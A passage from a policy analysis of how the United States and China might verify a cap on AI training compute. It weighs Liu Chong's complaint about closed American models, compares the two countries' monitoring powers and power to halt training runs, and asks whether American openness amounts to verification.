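Government computing is more closed. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment, according to Asia Society. The agency's El Capitan supercomputer does classified weapons work on about 44,000 AMD chips. Together they have roughly the peak FP16 performance of 43,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two months. Beijing knows the machine's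 size from the Top500 list, but not what it is running. Gao Zhikai, a Chinese commentator, complained in an interview with the news site 观察者网 that the Pentagon had signed agreements with eight AI companies in May to give them secret military data. Even if Beijing knows which companies are involved, it can't tell from that how much compute they will use.

### Liu Chong's complaint about closed models

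Liu Chong directs a center for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which has links to China's Ministry of State Security. On September 28 he published an article on what the AI dialogue should do. Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI* summarizes his argument, citing the South China Morning Post. Liu argues that AI changes too fast for a fixed line between safe and unsafe, so the two countries should track how the risks change and agree on a response for each level of risk. They would first need common definitions of dangerous autonomy, of a security incident, and of the circumstances in which developers should slow or stop training.

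Liu also wants closer supervision of the companies that build leading models. He says most advanced American models are closed, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge their risks, and he calls on the companies to publish more voluntarily. He does not ask either country to share model parameters or core technology. He wants a minimum level of cooperation that could continue as competition grows.

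Closed models are harder to assess than open ones. Outsiders can download an open model, count its parameters and test it without the developer watching. A closed model's owner can restrict those tests and change the model between them.

The complaint matters less for a compute limit, because opening every released model would reveal nothing about unreleased ones, and a company could leave a forbidden run out of anything it published voluntarily. Liu's idea of agreeing on when training should stop is more relevant, but it needs the kind of inspection that his minimal framework avoids.

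Chinese companies are also open to criticism. Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed. Only five of China's ten leading AI companies reported safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to a Beijing consultancy cited in NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but no independent evaluator has a right to continuing access during training, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express's *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. These criticisms don't refute Liu's point about American models, since both governments' complaints would be justified.

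### The two countries compared

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Domestic monitoring** | A national platform covered 59% of AI capacity in July 2026 but collects little about workloads | No federal register of AI compute. Companies keep records, and some states require safety reports |
| **Power to stop a run** | Strong over civilian companies once officials find the run. Civilian agencies can't stop the army | No general legal power. Officials can use pressure, export rules or an emergency order that courts may overturn |
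| **Outside visibility of sites** | Satellites can show most large undisguised sites. Public documents are fewer and easier to withdraw | Satellites, plus permits, company filings, lawsuits and local news |
| **Outside visibility of workloads** | Very poor, though some developers publish training details | Very poor, and leading developers publish few training details |
| **Leaks** | Rare and dangerous for the source | More common, but often late. Leaking classified information is a crime |

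The two countries differ most in the government's power to stop a run. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes Beijing's likely response to a rogue AI as pulling the plug, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. An American president who tried this would soon face a legal challenge. But the table describes current law, and Congress could change the American entry with one statute. Neither government could make the other's workloads visible by changing its own laws.

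### Is openness a form of verification?

American openness is nearly enough to verify a cap on the size of data centers. To hide a 200-megawatt site, the White House would have to keep a local permit office, a power company, hundreds of construction workers and the nearest newspaper quiet. Most of them don't answer to the president, so their records pass the test of being hard for the host government to fake. The government could avoid some of this scrutiny by building on a military base, but the site would still be visible in satellite images.

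Openness mainly makes it more likely that someone will eventually expose a breach of a limit on training runs. Suppose journalists, courts and whistleblowers would expose 60% of secret company runs within a year, but only 20% of secret government ones. If Beijing initially puts the chance of each at 10%, a year without a scandal should lower its estimate to about 4% for companies and 8% for the government. The numbers are invented, but the lack of a scandal would do little to reassure Beijing about secret government runs, which it had most reason to fear.

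Exposure can also come too late to serve as a warning. The National Security Agency began wiretapping some Americans' international communications without warrants in October 2001. The New York Times reported this in December 2005, after holding the story for a year at the government's request.

Washington can also withdraw some of what it publishes. In June, officials reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing center to stop publishing its evaluations of models while the government carried out the new executive order. An agreement could make existing openness more dependable. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. A compute agreement could include a similar promise and require the United States and China to keep publishing building permits and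 records of chip sales.

This would require more new disclosure from China, which publishes less than the United States. Beijing can already read American permits and filings, so Washington could not expect much in return for them. It would probably have to offer access to information that is now closed, including records of the computing jobs American laboratories run, and some assurance about classified computing.
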